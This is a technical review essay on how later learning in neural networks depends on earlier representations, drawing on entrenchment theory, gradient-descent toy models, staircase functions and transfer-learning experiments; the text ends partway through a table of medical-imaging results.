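# Measuring how much later learning depends on earlier representations in neural networks

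## What does it mean for later learning to depend on an earlier representation?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a recording of speech, into an output, such as a transcript, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's numbers using adjustable multipliers called weights. Training begins with random weights. The network processes an example, and a program measures the error in its output, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. After many thousands of these updates, what the network has learned is stored in its weights. Researchers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so they can examine the network as it was at each of those moments.

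A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in that layer. A feature is a property of the input, such as a sound being a vowel, that the representation encodes, often as a direction in the space of possible activity patterns. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Representation biases*. They count a pattern as a representation only if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and intervening on the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The intervention requirement takes more work to check, and many measurements satisfy only the decoding requirement.

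Large networks are usually trained in phases. Pretraining comes first and is broad, often using general text from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, narrower phase that starts from the pretrained weights. There can be more than one later phase. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a developer pretrains a language model, post-trains it on a small dataset to add some capability, and hands it to a customer, whose own fine-tuning tends to damage that capability. Except at the very start of pretraining, new learning begins in a network that already has features. It may build on those features or overwrite them, and the problem is how to measure which it does.

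### One survival, three explanations

People adopted abroad in early childhood often lose their first language, yet relearn its sounds faster than people who never heard it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reproduced this in speech-recognition networks. They trained a network on German for 8,400 updates, then switched it abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates of French, its accuracy at predicting the next fragment of a German transcript had dropped to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%), so by this measure it had lost its German. Its French accuracy ended up about the same as that of a network trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). When trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only network and 12.8% fewer than a network trained on English before French, so most of the speedup came from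 the earlier training on German in particular.

Something the network learned in the German phase had durability, meaning that it survived further training on other data. One possible reason is timing, or when in training the network first learned it. German may have had a lasting effect because it came first, while the network was still unformed. Another possible reason is volume, the total amount of training on something, since enough training may strengthen what the network learned so much that later training can't erase it. A third is representational depth, which is how much later learning builds on a representation. If the network learned French using sound features it had already learned from German, later updates could not change those features much without making its French worse, so the features stayed.

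Psychologists who study reading have debated much the same alternatives. Adults read early-learned words faster than late-learned ones, and retain them longer in ageing, aphasia and Alzheimer's disease. In *A computational model of reading across development*, Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne describe two explanations: people fit later words into a network of meanings that already contains the early ones, or the system is more plastic early on. Children also tend to learn frequent words first, so early words get more exposure, but frequency does not account for the whole effect. Chang and colleagues also describe a small model by Steyvers and Tenenbaum in which each new concept attaches to existing ones, so early words end up with more links. In that model, learning a word early causes more to be built on it, which is the main reason timing and representational depth are so hard to separate.

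If volume were the whole explanation, a longer first phase should leave a bigger trace in the speech networks. Plantinga and colleagues measured the trace as leftover similarity to networks trained only on the lost language. Averaged over four language pairs, it rose from about 4% to about 8% as the first phase grew from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, then levelled off, and had begun to decline by 8,400. One pair, English to French, kept rising. The levelling off in the average counts against a simple volume account, at least over this rather narrow range. Timing is harder to rule out, because the lost language always came first. Standard training recipes shrink the weight updates late in training, which could preserve early traces by default, but Plantinga and colleagues ruled out this crude version of the timing explanation by leaving that step out.

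Their own explanation is close to representational depth, and they support it largely by where the trace is found. It is in layers 1 to 4 of the encoder, the twelve-layer part that processes the audio, and is virtually absent from layers 5 to 12. They argue that because the network computes higher categories from lower ones, revising a low layer would disrupt everything above it. This is plausible, but a feature's location doesn't establish how much depends on it. Experimenters can separate timing from volume by design, as Feng and colleagues did when they fixed the total amount of data for a capability and varied only how much of it came early. Testing representational depth requires holding both timing and volume fixed while varying what later learning builds on.

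### What "foundational" can mean

It is easy to confuse where a feature is located with how much later learning depends on it, because words like "deep" and "foundational" have several meanings. A foundational feature might be in a layer near the input (confusingly, engineers use "deep" for layers far from it), learned early in training, or responsible for a large share of its layer's activity. It might also be one on which many later features build, which is the only one of these senses that means representational depth.

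Representations learned early in training can be far from the input. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the last step of four language models, which turns the final representation into predictions about the next word. In all four, this step reorganizes most within the first few percent of training. Features learned early may also decay later. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features identified in this last step peaked early and then decayed. Nearly all of these belong to the first moments of training, since an analysis that started at update 256 put only 0.02% of features in that group.

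How much of a layer's activity a feature explains is also a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a small network trained to output two properties of its input, an easy one (a simple linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network computed both from the same layer with the same kind of final step, and its outputs for both were perfect on new data. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in that layer's activity, and the hard one about 5%. This gap is partly due to the order of learning, since features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the activity, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. So a feature can explain ten times as much of the activity as another partly because the network learned it earlier, even if the network depends on it no more than on the other.

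### Counting what lies downstream

Biology has a more exact way to describe what depends on what. In *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution*, Schank and Wimsatt (1987) set out the idea of generative entrenchment to explain why some parts of a developing organism change so little over evolution. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) defines the idea using a graph whose nodes are parts, processes or events, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the first has consequences for the second. A node's generative entrenchment is the size of what lies downstream of it, and the simplest measure is the number of other nodes reachable from it by following the arrows.

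Suppose an image network has six features. Edges (A) feed into corners (B) and curves (C), which both feed into letter shapes (D). Separately, colour (E) feeds into traffic lights (F).

| Feature | Arrows to | Everything downstream | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | D | D | 1 |
| C | D | D | 1 |
| E | F | F | 1 |
| D, F | none | none | 0 |

A has three dependents (D counts once, although two paths lead to it), and E has one. Other things being equal, the theory predicts that A will be harder to change than E, because changing A could break more dependents.

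Wimsatt and Schank tested the consequences in simulation. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had modelled networks of 20 genes and 20 connections, in which mutations rewired connections at random and selection penalised every lost connection equally. After 1,000 generations, about 45% of the good connections had been lost. When Wimsatt and Schank made the penalty grow with the number of nodes downstream, the total loss was similar, around half, but it fell almost entirely on connections with few nodes below them. They had assumed a larger penalty for breaking an entrenched connection, but the simulation showed that small differences in penalty were enough to decide which connections lasted. It does not show whether anything similar holds for a network under gradient training, where no population competes.

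An important weakness of the count is that it includes the arrow from B to D whether or not D needs B. If curves alone are enough to recognise letter shapes, D still counts as a dependent of B, even though losing B would not affect D. A's count has the same problem. Suppose that, without edges, the network would have learned letter shapes another way, perhaps straight from the pixels. If D takes 1,000 updates to learn with A and 1,100 without it, D's dependence on A amounts to a 10% delay. If there were no other way to learn letter shapes, D would never appear without A, but A's count would be three in both cases.

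Wimsatt and Schank write that duplication and redundancy should reduce entrenchment because they reduce dependence on any particular component, and they acknowledge that their models did not deal adequately with either. They call their definition "deliberately vague" and say it can be made operational in various ways. They also point out that the plain count treats every causal link as equally important, and they warn against inferring entrenchment from timing. Changes early in development usually have wide effects, but some have few, and a mutation in an inactive gene may have none.

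Applying the idea to a trained network means deciding what an arrow stands for. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 38 composite tasks out of simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They found that language models mostly master the components before the composite. Their arrows come from the design of the tasks, and they note that these need not match any dependency inside the model. They also describe earlier work on "skill graphs", where an arrow from one skill to another means that training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. This definition already allows for the model learning the second skill by another route that takes more data.

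In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) come closest to an entrenchment count inside a language model. They decomposed the activity of Pythia-160M, a small twelve-layer language model, into features at seven checkpoints and identified 51 that stayed stable through most of training. Of these, 37 were present after the first 1% of training. Following arrows from the 51, they could reach 1,535 (64%) of the 2,408 features active at the end.

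The arrows record co-firing rather than representational depth. Roughly, one feature points to another if it is active on most of the words that activate the other, and more often than expected by chance. Two features can fire on the same words because certain things often appear together in English, even if neither feature feeds into the other. One worked example lists four features in layer 2 as direct descendants of a feature in layer 8, although no information flows from layer 8 back to layer 2 while the model reads a text.

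Stecher and colleagues also removed the 51 features. Prediction error rose by 0.90 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), while removing a similar number of narrow features with nothing below them had almost no effect. Essentially all of the rise came from 19 features that respond mostly to stray characters, separators and other hard-to-interpret fragments. Removing these alone raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide margin of error. Removing the other 32, which have readable meanings such as sentence openings and causal nouns, raised it by only 0.001 nats, even though they had passed the same tests for persistence and position in the hierarchy. Some of them are as far up as layer 8, so here too, nearness to the input is distinct from the other properties.

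### Inheritance, reliance and learning dependence

"Dependence on an earlier representation" can refer to three quantities, and each calls for its own comparison.

Inheritance is how much of an earlier representation remains after later training. Measuring it means comparing the network before and after that training, or comparing it with a network that has a different history, and testing whether they are more similar than two unrelated networks would be.

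Reliance is how much removing the representation from the finished network lowers its performance. Stecher and colleagues measured this with their 51 features.

Learning dependence is how much worse or slower later learning would have been without the representation. Measuring it takes two training runs, one with the representation and one without. In the letter-shape example, it is the difference between 1,100 updates and 1,000.

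The speech networks show why the labels matter. The leftover similarity to German-only networks measures inheritance. The 14.3% saving measures learning dependence, but for relearning German. To test whether representational depth explains why the trace lasted, we need to measure learning dependence for French, since the network was learning French while the trace survived. Plantinga and colleagues report that the German-first network reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than the French-only one. Some of that head start may be an artefact of their training recipe, which gradually increases the size of the updates over the first 12,000, so a network starting on French from scratch takes its first steps with small updates. Even at face value, the result shows that the network learned French faster after German, but not which German features helped. Measuring reliance would require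 another experiment that deletes the trace from the finished network and then tests its French.

A representation can matter for learning and then fall out of use. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes a simulated network of spiking units, some of them modelled on a rare type of brain cell. Networks trained without these special units reached a working solution less reliably, although those that reached one performed just as well. Of the networks trained with the special units, 80% kept full performance when the units were removed at test time, so the units would look nearly useless if measured by reliance. The parallel is loose because the units are components, not representations, but the result shows that a test on the finished network can miss a dependence that existed only during learning.

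Detecting that kind of dependence requires intervening in training. *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, a 2026 preprint by the same group as the Pythia study, reports that corrupting the boundaries between coarse categories impairs the later learning of fine ones. However, a corrupted category may do harm that an absent one would not. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the early features in place and penalised further movement along the directions in which representations had shifted early on. New tasks then took longer to learn than when the penalty fell on random directions. Later learning there depended on being able to change representations along those earlier directions, which is related to depending on an early feature but is not the same.

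*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, a representation that persists without being relied on. The researchers pretrained a network on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of them. The network soon stopped producing the deleted variants, but its internal representations continued to treat them as equivalent to the permitted ones for orders of magnitude more updates. Because the fine-tuning text never contained deleted variants, being able to interpret them could not contribute to performance on that text. Yet when the researchers placed deleted variants in the context, the network used them correctly to predict what came next. Whether a network relies on a representation therefore always depends on which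 inputs are considered. A small English–French model behaved much the same after fine-tuning on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth update, and its representations of French began to degrade only after that. Until they did, it recovered French at once when French text returned.

Noise seems to have eventually erased the unused representations. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, altered the time to forgetting in the proportion expected if random changes were accumulating, rather than steady change in one direction. On this account, fine-tuning did not specifically remove or protect the old features, which lasted because random drift is slow. A feature can therefore survive a long stretch of further training even when no new learning depends on it, so its survival alone is weak evidence of representational depth.

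## Why would a network build on old features instead of replacing them?

At each update, gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to how much that weight affects the error. It has no separate rule for keeping old features, so any tendency to reuse them must result from these updates. A network with two weights is enough to show how this can happen.

### The smallest case

The network multiplies its input x by a weight a, then multiplies the result by a second weight b, so its output is abx. The target is sx. Here a is the feature (how strongly the hidden unit responds to x), b is the feature's connection to the output, and u = ab is the strength of the response that the network has learned. Assume that x² averages 1 and that the updates are small enough to treat training as continuous. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

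da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other one. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal they stay equal, so a² and b² are both u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived and solved this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. A feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so one at exactly zero never grows, and one near zero grows very slowly at first. With s = 1, the time to reach half strength from a starting strength u₀ is ½ ln((1 − u₀)/u₀), which is about 3.45 for u₀ = 0.001 and 1.10 for u₀ = 0.1. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) updates. In a network with a single weight, the same difference in starting strength would hardly change the time (0.69 against 0.59), because that weight's growth is not proportional to its size.

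If the target is then set to zero, as if a later phase of training penalised the old response, the equation becomes du/dt = −2u². A feature at full strength takes 4.5 units to fall to 0.1, 49.5 to fall to 0.01, and about 500 to fall to 0.001. Its decline slows because a weak feature causes little error and its weights pass on little of that error. If the original training resumes when the feature is at 0.1, relearning to half strength takes 1.10 units instead of the 3.45 it took from 0.001. The speech networks that relearned German faster showed a similar but much smaller saving.

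If later inputs never activate the feature, it does not change. Every update to a and b contains a factor of x², so when x is zero both weights stay the same, whatever the target is.

### Why the old feature wins

Suppose the network must now learn a new output from x, and two hidden units could supply it. The old unit already responds strongly to x (a = 1) but has no connection to the new output (b = 0). The other unit is nearly blank, with a and b both about 0.03, giving it a strength of 0.001. Both units receive the same error signal. At first, the old unit's connection to the output grows about thirty times as fast as the blank unit's, and this growth removes the error that would have trained the blank unit. Solving the equations to the end shows that the old unit supplies 99.6% of the new output and the blank unit 0.4%.

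The network builds on the old feature here because this reduces the error sooner. The new output reaches half strength in about 0.60 units of time if only the old unit is available, compared with 3.45 if only the blank unit is. The difference between these times is the learning dependence of the new output on the old feature.

The same equations show how later learning affects durability. In this example, one feature feeds two outputs at full strength, an old one and a later one. The old output's target is then set to zero while training continues on the later one. After 5 units of time, a is still about 1, whereas without the later output it would have fallen to 0.30. The later output has preserved the representation, as the hypothesis of representational depth predicts. But the old output has fallen below 0.01, compared with 0.09 without the later output. It faded faster because a strong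 feature produces large updates in all its connections, including its connection to the old output. If the old training returns, the old output reaches half strength in about 0.6 units, compared with 1.15 without the later output. So building on a feature can preserve the representation and speed up relearning while making the old behaviour disappear sooner, and a test of behaviour alone would wrongly suggest that later learning had made the representation less durable.

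This toy case leaves out a lot. It involves only one property of the input, whereas a real network uses the same weights for many features, so training on unrelated inputs can still change those weights. It has no noise, which seems to have eventually erased the unused grammar in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. It also has no weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every update, and no features computed from other features.

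### Strong regularities first

When there are many features, the theory can help predict the order in which a network learns them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. One of their examples has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and properties such as "can move" and "has petals". Saxe and colleagues split the statistical relation between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength s. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another trees from flowers.

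When the weights start small, each pattern follows the equation for u above and takes time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn. The animal–plant distinction explains more of the data than the finer ones, so the network learns it first. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can also learn in stages. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned one group of positions at a time when trained on sequences whose earlier positions differed in importance.

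Learning broad categories before fine ones is not by itself evidence of learning dependence. In the exact solution, each pattern grows independently, and the learning order reflects only the strength of each pattern. The network doesn't build its concept of birds on its concept of animals, so removing the animal–plant pattern from the data would leave the time to learn birds and fish unchanged. But this solution assumes starting weights that keep the patterns apart inside the network. From random starting weights, the patterns interfere and delay one another, and deep linear networks can even show critical periods, in which early training has outsized effects.

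### Lazy and rich training

How much a feature changes during training depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. If the two-weight network starts at a = 10 and b = 0 with a target of 1, the connection b only has to grow to about 0.1, while a moves from 10 to 10.0005. This is lazy training, in which the features barely change and the network fits the task by recombining them. If a and b both start at 0.03, each must grow about thirtyfold. This is rich training, in which the task reshapes the features. Real networks can fall anywhere between the two.

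A network that fine-tunes lazily keeps nearly all of its earlier representation, including any parts that are useless for the new task. High similarity before and after fine-tuning may therefore reflect only large weights, rather than the usefulness of the inherited features. Lazy pretraining leaves the network with much the same features it had at random initialization, so there is little worth reusing.

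### When pretrained features help, and when they get in the way

Whether rich pretraining helps depends on how well the features it produces suit the new task. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) analyze this for deep linear networks, using tasks that are each a weighted sum of the inputs. They prove that rich pretraining, with unlimited data and very small starting weights, collapses the network's hidden features onto a single direction, the old task's. If the experimenter then freezes those features and trains only the output weights, the network can represent only the part of the new task that lies along that direction. However much new data there is, the remaining error is sin²θ of the new target's variance, where θ is the angle between the two tasks' weights. That is 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees.

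Fine-tuning all the weights removes this floor. Suppose there are n noise-free training examples, fewer than the number of inputs d. The examples determine the solution along a fraction n/d of the directions and contain no information about the rest. Along the undetermined directions, a network trained from scratch has weights of zero, while a fine-tuned network keeps the old task's weights. The error is (1 − n/d)(2 − 2 cos θ) after fine-tuning and 1 − n/d after training from scratch. Pretraining therefore helps if cos θ is above ½ (an angle under 60 degrees) and hurts if it is below. With n equal to half of d, training from scratch gives an error of 0.50, while fine-tuning gives 0.13 if the tasks are 30 degrees apart and 0.83 if they are 80 degrees apart. Once n exceeds d, training reaches the same single best solution from either start, so the final error no longer depends on pretraining.

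The gap between the fine-tuned error and the from-scratch error measures learning dependence for the whole pretrained network, not for a single feature. It is negative when old features make the new learning worse. The model also shows that inheritance can occur without protection by later learning. The network keeps what it learned from the old task where the new data do not determine the solution, because the new training does not change it there.

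*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) considers less extreme pretraining, which strengthens the old task's direction but leaves the others usable. With unlimited pretraining data, freezing the resulting features and training only the output beats starting from scratch whenever the two tasks overlap at all. In the limit of extremely rich pretraining, only one usable direction remains, and the sin²θ floor returns. Scarce pretraining data can also do harm, because the network strengthens directions that reflect chance patterns in the sample.

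Lauditi and colleagues also studied nonlinear networks whose features can change in both phases. Pretraining on a linear function helped them learn its square from 100 examples. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a second-degree one, even though both depended on similar directions in the input. So a shared input direction isn't enough for pretraining to help if the old features respond to it in the wrong way. Making the second phase richer sped up early progress on the new task but made the network forget more of the old one.

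*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies that tension between using old features and changing them. Its networks are even simpler, with a separate chain of weights for each input, and the output weights are reset between pretraining and fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data allow many solutions, the starting weights determine which one training reaches. The paper distinguishes four regimes.

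| Fine-tuning regime | Solutions that training favours | What happens to old features |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Few inputs, old or new | The network selects features afresh |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Inputs that pretraining used | The network reuses them with little change |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Small weights spread over many inputs | Pretraining gives no advantage |
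| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Few inputs, preferably ones that pretraining used | The network reuses and refines them |

They prove a limit on the last regime. A network can partly reuse pretrained features and partly refine them, but it can't do both to the maximum. One score measures how strongly the solution favours pretrained features, from 0 (weakest) to −1 (strongest). Another measures how strongly it favours using few inputs, which is their sign of rich learning, from 2 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). The two scores always add up to at least 1, so a network that depends on pretraining as strongly as possible (−1) must score 2 on the other measure, which is fully lazy.

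Starting the earlier layers with relatively small weights moves a network towards that compromise, because the features are still small enough after pretraining for fine-tuning to reshape them. Anguita and colleagues tested this on ResNets, a standard type of image network. They pretrained on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned on the remaining two, using fifty random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers' starting weights improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, although the ranking of the different scales was not always consistent. The experiments did not control how many features the two tasks shared, so they are better evidence for starting with small weights than for the theory's explanation of why it helps.

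### Features that need earlier features

In the models so far, a new task can reuse an old feature, but the network never needs one feature to find another. With staircase functions, it does. Suppose there are d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃. Knowing x₁ and x₂ gives no information about the product, because x₃ is as likely to flip its sign as to keep it. A network with random weights therefore gets almost no signal about which three inputs matter. Adding two lower steps makes the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The first input is correlated with this target by itself, so the network finds it quickly. Once the network represents x₁, it has only one input left to find in x₁x₂, and once it represents x₁x₂, it has only one left to find in x₁x₂x₃.

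In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a ten-step staircase on 30 inputs. A five-layer network learned the whole staircase almost perfectly, including its top term, the product of ten inputs. When the target was the top term alone, the same network with the same settings learned nothing useful. During training on the staircase, the network learned the terms in order, from the simplest to the most complex.

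*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) estimates the size of the advantage. A full staircase should take on the order of d training steps, while a lone product of k inputs should take on the order of dᵏ⁻¹. For the three-input example with d = 100, that is roughly 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the staircase has gaps, the time depends on the largest number of new inputs the network must find at once. The paper conjectures this rule in general and proves it for a class of functions and two-layer networks under a modified training procedure. The rule also assumes a fresh example at every step, and reusing examples would probably reduce the data needed.

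The gap between 100 and 10,000 steps is an almost pure example of learning dependence, and counting downstream features would not capture its size. Staircase functions do not test whether early features last, because the lower terms stay in the target throughout. Keeping those terms directly lowers the loss, whether or not anything builds on them.

Deeper networks can combine learned features in larger steps. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied targets in which each level multiplies together features from the level below. With eight inputs, the network learns pairs such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, combines them into products of four, and then into the product of all eight. They prove that a network whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of d can learn such targets efficiently. They also prove that networks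 with a fixed number of layers, under certain limits on their size and weights, cannot even approximate some of them. In this case, how far a feature is from the input does reflect which features it builds on, but only because the target has that structure.

These proofs for deep networks train one layer at a time, so later learning cannot disturb earlier features. Ordinary training changes every layer at once, which is sometimes necessary. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) constructs a "deep staircase" in which the network can learn the next features only after an error signal from later layers corrects the earlier ones. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), transformers learned an artificial task in stages, and freezing a layer during certain periods delayed or prevented the later stages. Later learning can therefore depend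 on an earlier representation and also require it to change, so a feature that many others build on does not necessarily stay fixed.

### Adding a feature without losing the old ones

A network can also add a feature while barely changing the old ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves this for a task that needs m features from pretraining and one new feature. The network starts fine-tuning with m hidden units that already match the old features, plus a very small unit pointing in a random direction. The output weights then learn much faster than the hidden units. Under this procedure, smaller hidden units turn faster, so the small unit aligns with the new feature before the large ones have moved noticeably. The small unit was the slow one in the two-weight example, but here the fast output weights compensate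 for its size, and none of the old features can substitute for the new one.

The number of fine-tuning examples required grows in proportion to d, however many old features there are, while learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. Pretraining therefore saves a lot of data, even though the network does not compute the new feature from the old ones. The old features help by accounting for their own share of the output, which leaves the missing feature as the main source of error. This dependence involves no staircase, but a measurement that only compared learning speeds would not distinguish it from one that does.

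The proof assumes that pretraining recovered the old features exactly, that all the features are at right angles, and that d is at least on the order of m². Simulations with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples relaxed the right-angle assumption and gave similar results. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one learning rate for all layers, also fitted the training data almost perfectly there. But it distorted the old features and did worse on new data than the procedure with fast output weights, which left those features nearly intact. The new task depended equally on the old features in both cases, so that dependence was not enough to preserve them.

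## What does a network lose if it must learn a new task without some of its old layers?

Researchers can test how much later learning depends on earlier layers by removing some of those layers before the later learning starts. They copy part of a trained network into a new one, fill the other layers with fresh random weights (reinitialization), and train the result on the new task. Some also freeze the copied layers. Because the network has to learn without the removed layers, the drop in its score estimates learning dependence. Resetting a layer after the network has finished learning instead measures how much the trained network relies on that layer to perform the task.

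### The share of the gain kept

A drop in score means little unless we know how much pretraining helped in the first place. The comparison therefore needs three runs: one from random weights (scratch), one from all the pretrained weights (full transfer) and one from only some of them (partial transfer). Then

share of gain kept = (partial − scratch) / (full − scratch).

In a hypothetical example, an eight-layer network reaches 60% accuracy when trained from scratch and 80% with full transfer. With only layers 1 to 4 transferred, it reaches 75%, which keeps 15 of the 20 points gained from full transfer, a share of 0.75. With only layers 5 to 8 transferred, it reaches 62%, a share of 0.10. The two shares add up to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 appears only when both halves are present, perhaps because the upper layers use features that the lower ones compute. Shares can add up to more than 1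 if either half can supply the same benefit alone.

The formula is unreliable when pretraining barely helps. If scratch gives 79.5% and full transfer 80%, a chance variation of a quarter of a point in the partial run moves the share by half. The formula also uses full transfer as the best possible outcome, though partial transfer can do much better. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small transformers to remove duplicates from random sequences, then trained them to look up an item in a list of 30 pairs. Accuracy on the lookup task was 11.3% from scratch and 18.9% with full transfer. It was 88.9% when they transferred only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, and reinitialized the rest. The share kept is therefore about ten. The old attention layers were extremely useful, but transferring the other old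 layers with them removed most of the benefit.

### Copying and freezing the first layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, added layers with random weights above them, and trained only these new layers on B.

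A network trained on B from scratch classified 62.5% of new images correctly. Using A's first one or two layers gave almost the same accuracy. Using four or more lowered accuracy noticeably, which seems to mean that A's middle layers are too specialised for B.

As a control, Yosinski and colleagues ran the same procedure within a single task. They copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. The copied features had been learned on B, yet accuracy still fell when n was between 3 and 6, and it fell most when n was 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to one another while training together, and the new upper layers did not recover that arrangement when trained alone. This broken co-adaptation accounted for most of the loss in the A-to-B transplants when n was between 3 and 5. Specialisation to A was the main cause only when n was 6 or 7. Without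 the control, an experimenter would have located the specialised features too early in the network.

How far the tasks differ also matters. When A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones, freezing the copied layers cost up to 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Even these layers were better than frozen random ones, which brought the network close to chance once there were three or more of them. (Yosinski and colleagues point out that other training settings might have rescued the random layers. One of those networks failed to converge at all.)

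Letting the copied layers train along with the rest removed the losses and produced a small gain. Networks that started with layers from A beat the scratch network by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points if they had at least five such layers. The gain remained after 450,000 updates on B. Longer total training does not explain it, because networks that started with layers from B trained for just as long and barely improved.

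The unfrozen version measures learning dependence, which is small here, presumably because 645,000 images are enough to learn good features from scratch. The frozen version tests whether old features can replace new ones without any adjustment, so a poor result there doesn't show that the old features were no help.

### Reused features or better-scaled weights?

Copying a layer transfers the size of its weights as well as its features, and size alone can affect how fast a network learns. If random weights of the same size worked as well as the pretrained ones, the later learning would not depend on the old features.

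In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this on medical images. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced each layer's weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance, which keeps the layer's scale but destroys its features. The new task was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one.

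With 10,000 training images, ordinary random weights gave 93.3%, the rescaled random weights 94.4% and the pretrained weights 94.8%. Rescaling alone therefore gave 73% of the gain from pretraining. With 50,000 images it gave 50%. With 100,000, rescaling changed the result by −0.1 points and pretraining by 0.1, differences too small for their ratio of −100% to be meaningful. On the full set of about 250,000 images, pretraining raised the ResNet-50 only from 96.4% to 96.7% and barely helped a family of smaller networks.

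Pretraining still made learning faster, and so did the rescaled random weights. Raghu and colleagues then transferred pretrained layers from the bottom up and counted the steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Transferring the first layer saved more steps than any later addition. This is feature reuse in a sense, but the network trained just as well when they filled the first layer with hand-designed edge detectors (Gabor filters) instead. Later learning benefited from starting with edge detectors, whether or not earlier training had produced them.

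Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, left the old layers intact and altered the new task's images instead, cutting each image into square blocks and shuffling the blocks. Blocks of 224 by 224 pixels leave the image whole, while single-pixel blocks preserve only its collection of colours, so features for edges or shapes have nothing to respond to. They compared pretrained and random starting weights at each block size.

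For photographs and clip art, the advantage in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage comes from visual features. For rough sketches, it did not shrink in this way. Training speed, measured by average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data, stayed fairly stable with pretrained weights but dropped drastically with random ones. So pretraining sped up learning even on images that contained nothing for the pretrained visual features to detect. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values. Their experiment can't show whether the pretrained network had useful features for colour and brightness or just better-scaled weights.

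### How far the dispute can be settled

Both of these studies used convolutional networks, which scan small filters across an image, and their medical datasets had more than 200,000 images. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison on five medical datasets of very different sizes. They used two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A convolutional network's design includes some assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related, while DeiT, the simpler of the two transformers, must learn nearly all of this from data.

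The table gives some of their results, averaged over five runs. Each dataset has its own metric, and a perfect score is 1. The last column applies the formula above to the network that received only the scale of the pretrained weights.

| New task (images) | Network | Random | Scale only | Pretrained | Share kept by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (3,662) | ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 7% |
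| | DeiT | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 18% |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | −22% |
| | DeiT | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 13% |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | ResNet-50 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | −50% |
| | DeiT | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | −12% |
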